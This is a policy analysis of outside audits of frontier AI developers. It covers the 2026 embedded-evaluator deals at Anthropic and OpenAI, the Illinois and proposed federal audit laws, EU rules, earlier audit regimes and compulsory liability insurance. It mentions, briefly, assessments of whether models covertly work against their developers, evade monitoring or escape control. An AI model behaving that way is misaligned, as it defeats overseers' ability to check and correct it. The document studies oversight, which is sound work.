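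This result is harder to apply to AI. A technician can put a probe in a chimney, and another can repeat the reading a week later. No comparable instrument measures whether a model would help to build a weapon or try to escape its developer's control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Two honest teams may therefore disagree, which makes it difficult to pay for accuracy or punish error. Some narrower questions do have a true answer, such as how much computing power a training run used or whether a set of logs is complete. For the rest, a regulator could plant a known fault in a test model and see whether the auditor finds it.

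The trial also took place in a market where many auditors served hundreds of factories. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and only a handful of organisations can audit them. Even if a regulator assigned METR to a company at random, METR would know it would soon need access to that company again.

Finally, independence makes auditors more honest, but they still need reliable ways to test. Gujarat's auditors could have measured pollution accurately with ordinary equipment. AI auditors have no equivalent, so better incentives would probably help less in AI until testing methods improve.

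### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2026

No law required the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside assessors in the autumn of 2026. Both companies promised "employee-like" access in September and then bargained over the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that they had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

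In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepted that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It gave a team from METR office space, equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. However, the company kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

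OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

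| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assessing risk from Anthropic's models | Six staff, with access to internal tools much like an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; four months | Six staff; selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
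| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is to follow | Saved versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults; six weeks | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
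| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internal workings of models | Goodfire publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees point out what investigators have missed. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule will probably make engineers hesitate to report something embarrassing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak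 to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Neither company can suppress a report outright, but OpenAI's terms come close to giving it a veto over some kinds of evidence. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it won't be able to publish what it finds. Since a developer's most capable models may stay in-house for months, this could hide the most important results from the public. But the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to the same committee. It can also publish a list of the access that OpenAI refused.

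Delaying publication is easier to defend. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers routinely give a software owner a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. A fixed period protects the public, but an open-ended one would let the company hold back a finding until it no longer mattered.

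The first large test of Anthropic's redaction rights came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it did. In its pilot with four developers earlier in the year, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. The problem with a right to redact may therefore become visible only when the evidence is commercially valuable.

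Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what METR disclosed about its working conditions. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and new capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

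Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent at all because it has too few staff, its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standards of independence for accountants.

An auditor that a developer has chosen can still criticise it. In May, METR (2026) announced that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. But METR depends on donations, and a commercial IVO that depends on client fees would have more to lose.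 METR also agreed both times that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if it wanted to publish a finding that a model was too dangerous to keep running.

### Other ways to appoint an auditor

Random assignment would take the choice away from the developer, and Gujarat's regulator adopted it after the trial. In AI it would waste some expertise, because the few competent auditors have different skills. Goodfire, for example, studies the inner workings of models, while Apollo looks for scheming. Auditors also need months to learn how a company's systems work. A better arrangement would keep the main auditor in place for a few years and pick a second one at random to repeat part of the work, without the main auditor knowing in advance which part.

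Under a pooled fee, every frontier developer would pay into a common fund, which would pay the auditors. American listed companies already pay a similar levy to fund the body that inspects their auditors. Based on rough prices from Brundage and colleagues, high-assurance audits of half a dozen developers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, which the developers could easily afford. Auditors would also not have to rely on donations or gifts of computing power. But a pool would achieve little if each developer still picked its own auditor, because auditors would still have to please developers to get work.

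Government assignment fixes that. An agency could keep a list of approved auditors and send one to each developer, which takes much less expertise than doing the audits. It would have to resist pressure from companies that wanted a friendlier auditor and from politicians who wanted to punish a company with a hostile one. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations says that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. The article recommends giving the job to bodies with a record of serving the public, and suggests pairing the security expertise of the research institute RAND with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. While auditors remain so scarce, government assignment with a pooled fee looks like the most practical of these arrangements, provided the agency also has some of the work repeated.

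Weil would have an insurer hire the auditor, as part of a wider case for compulsory insurance. An insurer that must pay for the harm a developer causes has a reason to want an accurate audit, and this is the only arrangement in which whoever picks the auditor loses money if the auditor is wrong. The insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO or contract the work out to an independent firm. Car insurers in the United States already fund an institute that rates the safety of cars. Weil concedes that, for catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover, the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks he would require insurers to disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight.

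## Audit duties in law and what the early ones achieved

No American law yet requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has enacted a law that will require this from January 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026, but they face no penalty if they don't. The European Union's AI Act covers many more systems than any of these, but it lets most makers check their own systems.

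### Compliance and adequacy

Auditors can check compliance, meaning whether a developer followed its safety framework, or adequacy, meaning whether following the framework would keep the danger acceptably low. For example, a framework might require the developer to test every new model on questions about making pathogens, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 80 percent. A compliance auditor would check that the tests took place, that the scores are genuine and that safeguards were added when required. An adequacy auditor would ask why the threshold is 80 percent rather than 50, whether the questions cover anything a terrorist would need to know, and whether the safeguards work.

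Compliance is much easier to audit than adequacy. The auditor can compare a written text with the company's records, and two competent auditors should usually agree, whereas adequacy depends on judgments about which experts differ. But vague promises make a compliance audit easier to pass, so only an adequacy audit provides much evidence about whether a developer's models are safe.

### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

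Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws share most of their definitions and structure (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The main difference is Illinois's audit requirement. As the law firm Akerman pointed out before the signing, California and New York make developers publish safety plans but have no clear way of verifying that developers follow them.

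Large developers in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor with suitable expertise each year. The law firm Cooley explains that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, assess its internal controls, identify material deviations and recommend improvements where appropriate. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Most of the Act takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits start, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

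Lawyers at Akerman say the audit tests whether developers follow their own protocols, while lawyers at Cooley say it tests compliance with the Act. The difference is small, because the Act requires developers to follow their published frameworks. On Cooley's reading, an auditor could also fault a framework for omitting a required subject, such as the risk that models used inside the company will get around human oversight. On either reading, the auditor mainly checks compliance and has no clear mandate to decide whether the developer's thresholds are sensible.

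The fines are small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit would cost roughly the same, so a developer might lose no money by skipping its first audit. Publication probably matters more than the fines. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company withhold some communications with its lawyers. If developers bring much of the audit under privilege, it will be less useful to victims.

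### The FRONTIER Act: both kinds of audit

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has six sponsors in the House of Representatives, three from each party. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The House referred the bill to two committees when it was introduced on 23 July, and it had not advanced by early September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

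The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two examinations. In one, large developers would hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance with their own frameworks, as in Illinois. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor would get access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer could require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes.

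Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess adequacy at least every six months. This assessment would cover the models a developer uses internally as well as those it sells. It would follow a fixed timetable:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer cannot delay or soften it first.
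2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends that opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If an IVO learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to report it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether someone else can reproduce an IVO's findings. Repeating auditors' work in this way seems to have been an important part of the reform in Gujarat.

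The adequacy standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through certain routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An IVO would therefore have to weigh probabilities that nobody can estimate with much confidence. The standard also allows more danger from a more useful model. If a company persuaded its IVO that a model would probably speed up the cure of several diseases, the model could pass despite a risk that would rule out an ordinary chatbot. Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable in principle, but this standard lets companies use optimistic forecasts of the benefits to justify weak safeguards.

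The bill also has few provisions for what follows a bad assessment. A developer would face fines for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or not answering the report, but not directly for answering on time and then leaving the fault uncorrected. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when correction is compulsory, which might close this gap. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the company to suspend its work on the model, or the model's use, at first for up to 45 days. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A serious weakness that posed no imminent risk could still go uncorrected for some time.

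An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception gives an IVO some reason to list every fault it can think of, which would offset its incentive to be lenient but might make the important warnings harder to notice. Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO, because they would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious physical injury.

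The bill would bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. This would probably end the Illinois audits, though a court might have to decide whether duties Illinois had already enacted count as new. The national system would be stronger for the largest companies, but Illinois could no longer test its own approach, and no state audits would remain as a backup if federal officials enforced the law weakly.

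### The White House accord and Amodei's proposal

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outsider assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

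The outside reviewer may be an "auditor or evaluator" and must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This is mostly a compliance audit, because the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Anthropic and OpenAI could plausibly argue that their arrangements with METR and others already satisfy this requirement.

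The companies agreed on dates only in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. Each also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that day to review compliance, which is a softer commitment (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any audit had taken place. The first auditors may also start work with little to audit against, because the companies are to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

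In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His legislation would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block training it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to finish before a model's faults could affect its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large developers can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, but a law can exempt small companies, as Illinois and the FRONTIER Act do.

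### Self-assessment and outside testing in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which sorts most systems by use, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, lending or policing, to carry out a conformity assessment before sale. This checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the check itself. Makers of facial recognition and other biometric systems may do so only if they have fully applied official European standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, a testing organisation authorised by a member state. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, is assessed as part of that approval. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them to as late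 as December 2027.

Illinois and the EU both leave companies in control of an important part of the assessment. In Illinois, an outsider will judge a company largely by the company's own standard. The EU sets a public standard but usually lets companies assess themselves against it.

The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate the models and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not require them to use an outside evaluator. Developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could use it to avoid independent testing. Anthropic,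 Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint experts to do it.

In the table below, the Illinois figures come from Cooley and Latham & Watkins, and those for the FRONTIER Act come from the bill.

| Regime | Who is covered | Who judges what | How often | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
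| Illinois Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million a year | An auditor hired by the developer judges compliance | Yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Same computing threshold; over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | An auditor hired by the developer judges compliance | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day |
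| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Same computing threshold; over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A licensed IVO hired by the developer judges adequacy | At least every six months | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | An outside auditor or evaluator judges whether controls work as intended | No set interval | No duty to publish | None |
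| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses | Usually the provider judges conformity with the Act | Before sale, and after substantial changes | Declaration of conformity | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code, general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Tied to each model's risk assessment | At most a summary | The Act's fines of €15 million or 3 percent, if the developer breaks the Act itself |

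Because the American thresholds are based on revenue, a lab that trains a very powerful model but sells almost nothing would fall outside both the Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act's audits, however much it spent. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so covering the smaller but dangerous models that worry Friedman would take another act of Congress.

### New York City's missing audits

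Under older audit mandates, some firms never had the audit done, some auditors did shallow work, and some findings led to nothing. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, had all three problems, but mainly the first.

The law covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the tool's selection rate for one group by its rate for the group selected most often. If the tool selects 40 in 100 men and 30 in 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law.

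For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these postings at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 percent, and the required notices to candidates from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs or overrides other factors in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer whose recruiters make the final decision can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that ignored the law.

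Nearly all the ratios in the posted audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the same pattern would appear if employers with bad results decided that the law did not apply to them. The posted audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

Even a completed audit was fairly shallow. It covered sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and an employer could often rely on data pooled from other employers that used the same tool. The law also set no pass mark, so an employer that posted a ratio of 0.5 could keep using the software, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

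Enforcement was also weak. New York's State Comptroller reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations but had received only two about hiring tools in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

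The figures show that the department missed problems that other officials could find in the same 32 companies. They don't give a rate of violation for the whole city, because the companies were not a random sample and the potential cases were not proven. Complaints were always a poor way to enforce this law, since a rejected candidate rarely knows that software was involved.

### Thorough-looking audits of large platforms

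The EU's Digital Services Act has had much less trouble getting audits done. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission decides which services are covered and publishes the list, so a company cannot exempt itself. The Commission can also fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The first large batch of reports appeared in late November 2024, mostly from the big accounting firms.

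Few platforms received a clean overall opinion, but under the Commission's rules a negative conclusion on even one duty makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors found that platforms met many of their individual duties, and the failures ranged from small paperwork faults to more serious ones. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to which platforms were dangerous, and readers have to work through long reports duty by duty.

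The auditors' methods also varied. The Commission's rules require a high level of confidence, but leave auditors a lot of discretion over which tests to run, how large a sample to take and how serious an error must be before it counts. Before the audit, the platform tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. These choices matter because many of the duties are vague. For example, a platform must handle complaints in a "timely" manner, and one auditor might accept a week where another would accept only a day. Two platforms that receive the same audit opinion may therefore have met quite different standards.

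The differences matter most for the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children's mental health. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment and held the right meetings, but judging whether the platform missed an important risk is much harder, and accountants have less experience of it. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which was cautious but left the public without an independent view where it was most needed.

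Little public evidence suggests that the audits have driven enforcement. The Commission opened investigations of X, TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and Temu before the first large batch of reports appeared, so those reports cannot have prompted them. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from one of these investigations. The Commission receives the full reports, including parts that platforms remove from the public versions, and may use them to decide what to ask next, but outsiders cannot measure that effect.

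A platform that does not get a clean opinion has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It may refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. This requirement has probably led to some repairs, since a written refusal would look bad in a later investigation. But there was no group of unaudited platforms for comparison, so it is hard to say how many repairs would have happened anyway.

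### What this means for frontier AI

Missing audits should be less common in frontier AI than they were in New York. Only a handful of companies meet the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and these are harder to reinterpret than how much software influences a recruiter. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to register and make their names public. Cooley describes similar registration duties in Illinois. If a well-known developer failed to post its report, journalists and rivals would notice within weeks.

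Shallow audits are a bigger danger. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require auditors to follow generally accepted practices, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Neither sets a minimum assurance level for the compliance audit, so an auditor could read a few documents, interview a few managers and report substantial compliance. The FRONTIER Act does better on adequacy, because it directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments and requires IVOs to disclose any material limit on what they could see. Illinois has until January 2028 to define a sufficient audit. If it doesn't, the first auditors and their clients will decide, much as platforms and their auditors did in Europe.

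Whether an audit report has consequences depends mostly on whether an official has the time and expertise to read it. Illinois will send the reports to an emergency management agency and an attorney general's office, which have no obvious reason to employ AI specialists. A report that describes a serious weakness in careful technical language might get no response. The state could reduce this risk cheaply by hiring a few specialists and requiring developers to fix each material deviation by a stated date or explain publicly why they had not.

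## Why developers might be required to carry insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for the harm a developer causes has more reason than a state office to act on a worrying audit report. But developers have little reason to buy insurance against the largest harms they could cause, so several scholars think governments should require it.

### Why a firm ignores losses it could never pay

The standard argument for compulsory insurance comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000 in damages. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because nobody can collect more.

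The same reasoning applies to a firm with assets A that could cause harm H. The firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Society is best off if the firm minimises the cost of care plus the whole of the expected harm:

x + p(x) × H

Under strict liability, the firm instead minimises the cost of care plus what it expects to pay:

x + p(x) × (the smaller of A and H)

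If the firm can pay for all the harm, the two formulas are the same. If H is larger than A, each reduction in risk saves the firm less than it saves everyone else, so the firm takes too little care. It may also run a dangerous activity that it should not run at all.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, and one of its systems has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. The expected harm would fall by 0.5 percent of $100 billion, or $500 million a year, so society should want the developer to take the precaution. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by 0.5 percent of that, or $50 million a year. Because this is less than the precaution costs, the developer declines to take it.

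The table shows how insurance would change the developer's choice. It assumes that the insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer from the precaution | Worth $300 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million | No |
| Full cover of $100 billion, with a premium that tracks care | $500 million | Yes |
| Full cover of $100 billion, with a flat premium | Nothing | No |
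| $2 billion of cover on top of its assets, with a premium that tracks care | $60 million | No |
| $20 billion of cover on the same terms | $150 million | No |
| $50 billion of cover on the same terms | $300 million | It breaks even |

If insurance covers all the harm and the premium depends on how careful the developer is, the developer pays $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so it takes the precaution. If the premium is flat, the developer pays the same either way and has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance, when it stood to lose its own $10 billion. But even a flat premium of $1 billion would do some good, because a developer that expected to earn only $400 million a year from the system would shut it down.

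Negligence law would narrow the gap but not close it. A developer that took the precaution would owe nothing if an accident happened anyway, so the precaution would eliminate its 1 percent annual chance of losing $10 billion, an expected saving of $100 million a year. That saving would still be too small for the developer to take the precaution.

The smaller policies matter most in practice, because nobody sells $100 billion of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion, and proposes a compulsory minimum of about $2 billion for frontier developers. In the example, neither amount would make the precaution worth buying. A modest mandate therefore has to rely on monitoring and conditions as well as price. The insurer could inspect the developer and refuse to cover it until it took the precaution.

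However, an insurer that has promised to pay at most $2 billion would save only $10 million a year from the precaution. A rival could drop the condition, charge $10 million more and win the customer. Conditions are more likely to work when they are cheap to meet, when the developer has underestimated a danger, or when the developer cannot buy cover elsewhere.

### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

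Trout concluded, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness (a company's inability to pay the damages it owes) is not the main problem that insurance could solve in AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt them. He thought a judgment of that size could bankrupt several younger companies and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but his figures for these companies are from mid-2025 and are now out of date.

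Shavell's model also leaves out future profits. When a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose all the profits they expected it to make, which for a fast-growing developer could be worth far more than its present assets. If the owners in the example valued those profits at more than $50 billion, they would take the precaution without any insurance. But the wish to survive can also make a company less careful. A startup that expects to run out of money if it falls behind its rivals may worry much more about falling behind than about a 1 percent chance of disaster.

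The judgment-proof argument for insurance is therefore strongest for smaller developers. The largest developers can already pay for any harm that a private insurer could cover, and $20 billion of insurance would make almost no difference in a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic. Insurance pools and government backstops might cover more of those losses, but the case for requiring the largest developers to buy ordinary insurance must depend mainly on other arguments.

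### Other grounds for compulsion

One reason to require insurance is to compensate victims. If the developer in the example caused the $100 billion disaster, its victims would recover at most ten cents on the dollar. A $2 billion policy would add only two cents. But if a developer with $1 billion caused a $3 billion accident, the same policy and the developer's own money would together cover the full loss. This reason holds even if insurance does nothing to prevent accidents.

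Competition is another reason developers may do too little to prevent disasters. Customers reward a developer for fixing everyday errors, but Trout argues that they do not reward it for preventing a disaster that will probably never happen, so a developer that spends heavily on prevention may fall behind its competitors. He cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Premiums alone would not solve the problem, because a developer that gained more from speed than it lost in higher premiums would pay them and carry on. Conditions of coverage that applied to every developer would help more, since meeting them would put none at a disadvantage. Ordinary regulation could do the same, so this is an argument for insurance only if insurers would choose better conditions than officials would.

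Founders may also be too optimistic. People tend to neglect very unlikely disasters, and Trout notes that technology startup founders are known for overconfidence. He adds that the company most willing to build a powerful system quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Voluntary insurance would miss such companies, because optimists buy less insurance. Compulsory insurance would make them pay a premium based on an insurer's estimate of the risk, although it is uncertain how well insurers can price AI risk.

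Even a realistic founder might refuse to buy cover. If the person in Shavell's example bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that he or she would never have borne. For the developer with $10 billion, it would be nine-tenths. Shavell shows that a party with few enough assets will buy no liability insurance, even if it dislikes risk. Weil notes that AI companies are already buying cover for their agents, but he does not expect them to insure voluntarily against catastrophes that they could never pay for. A government that wanted developers to carry such insurance would therefore have to require it.

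### How Weil's mandate would work

Weil's scheme, which puts insurers in the place of licensed verifiers, would work roughly as follows:

1. The government requires developers to carry liability insurance and sets a minimum amount for different circumstances. Developers remain liable for the harm they cause, and holding a policy gives them no legal protection.
2. The insurer assesses the developer. It looks at the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer has released its models.
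3. The insurer sets a premium and charges more where it cannot judge the risk. A developer can lower its premium by letting the insurer see more.
4. The insurer writes safety rules into the policy and keeps monitoring. If it finds a fault, it can make further cover depend on a repair.
5. The policy covers the whole company and comes up for renewal each year. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights, triggers a fresh assessment, but ordinary updates do not.
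6. The government checks that the insurer has enough money to pay claims and follows the usual rules of conduct.

Weil answers the objection that AI changes too fast to insure by pointing to annual policies. On cost, he argues that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums proportional to its risks. He thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford the premium.

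Weil expects his scheme to help even against catastrophes too large to insure, because the precautions that prevent insurable losses would largely reduce those dangers too. His example is the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's containment failed. A similar failure could do far more harm with a more dangerous model. He would also have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for part of the risk while it still has the money.

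Weil's claim that the government would not need AI expertise is less convincing. Officials would have to set the minimum cover, and they could not do that sensibly without some idea of how much damage a model might do. In the example, a minimum of $2 billion would change almost nothing, while $50 billion would be just enough.

Trout proposes a more specific design, a mandate that would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. It would bar insurers from excluding dangers they normally leave out, such as failures of critical infrastructure. He warns against a broader mandate with coverage limits of around $100 million, because he expects that insurers would spend little effort on each customer and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, so he has an interest in the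 market growing, though the company did not fund his research.

### When compulsion is justified

The best-known official proposal for compulsory AI insurance came from the European Parliament in 2020. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it asked the European Commission to propose one that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm and require them to insure against that liability. Operators of other systems would have been liable only if they were at fault.

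The Commission did not include the insurance duty in its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive. The proposal provided only for a later review of whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were necessary, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, criticised the Parliament's plan for using the wrong test. They think insurance should be compulsory only if an activity could do serious damage and the firm responsible might be unable to pay. High-risk systems do not always meet this test. European lawmakers treat hiring software as high-risk because it can violate people's dignity and rights, but a biased hiring tool is unlikely to bankrupt its operator.

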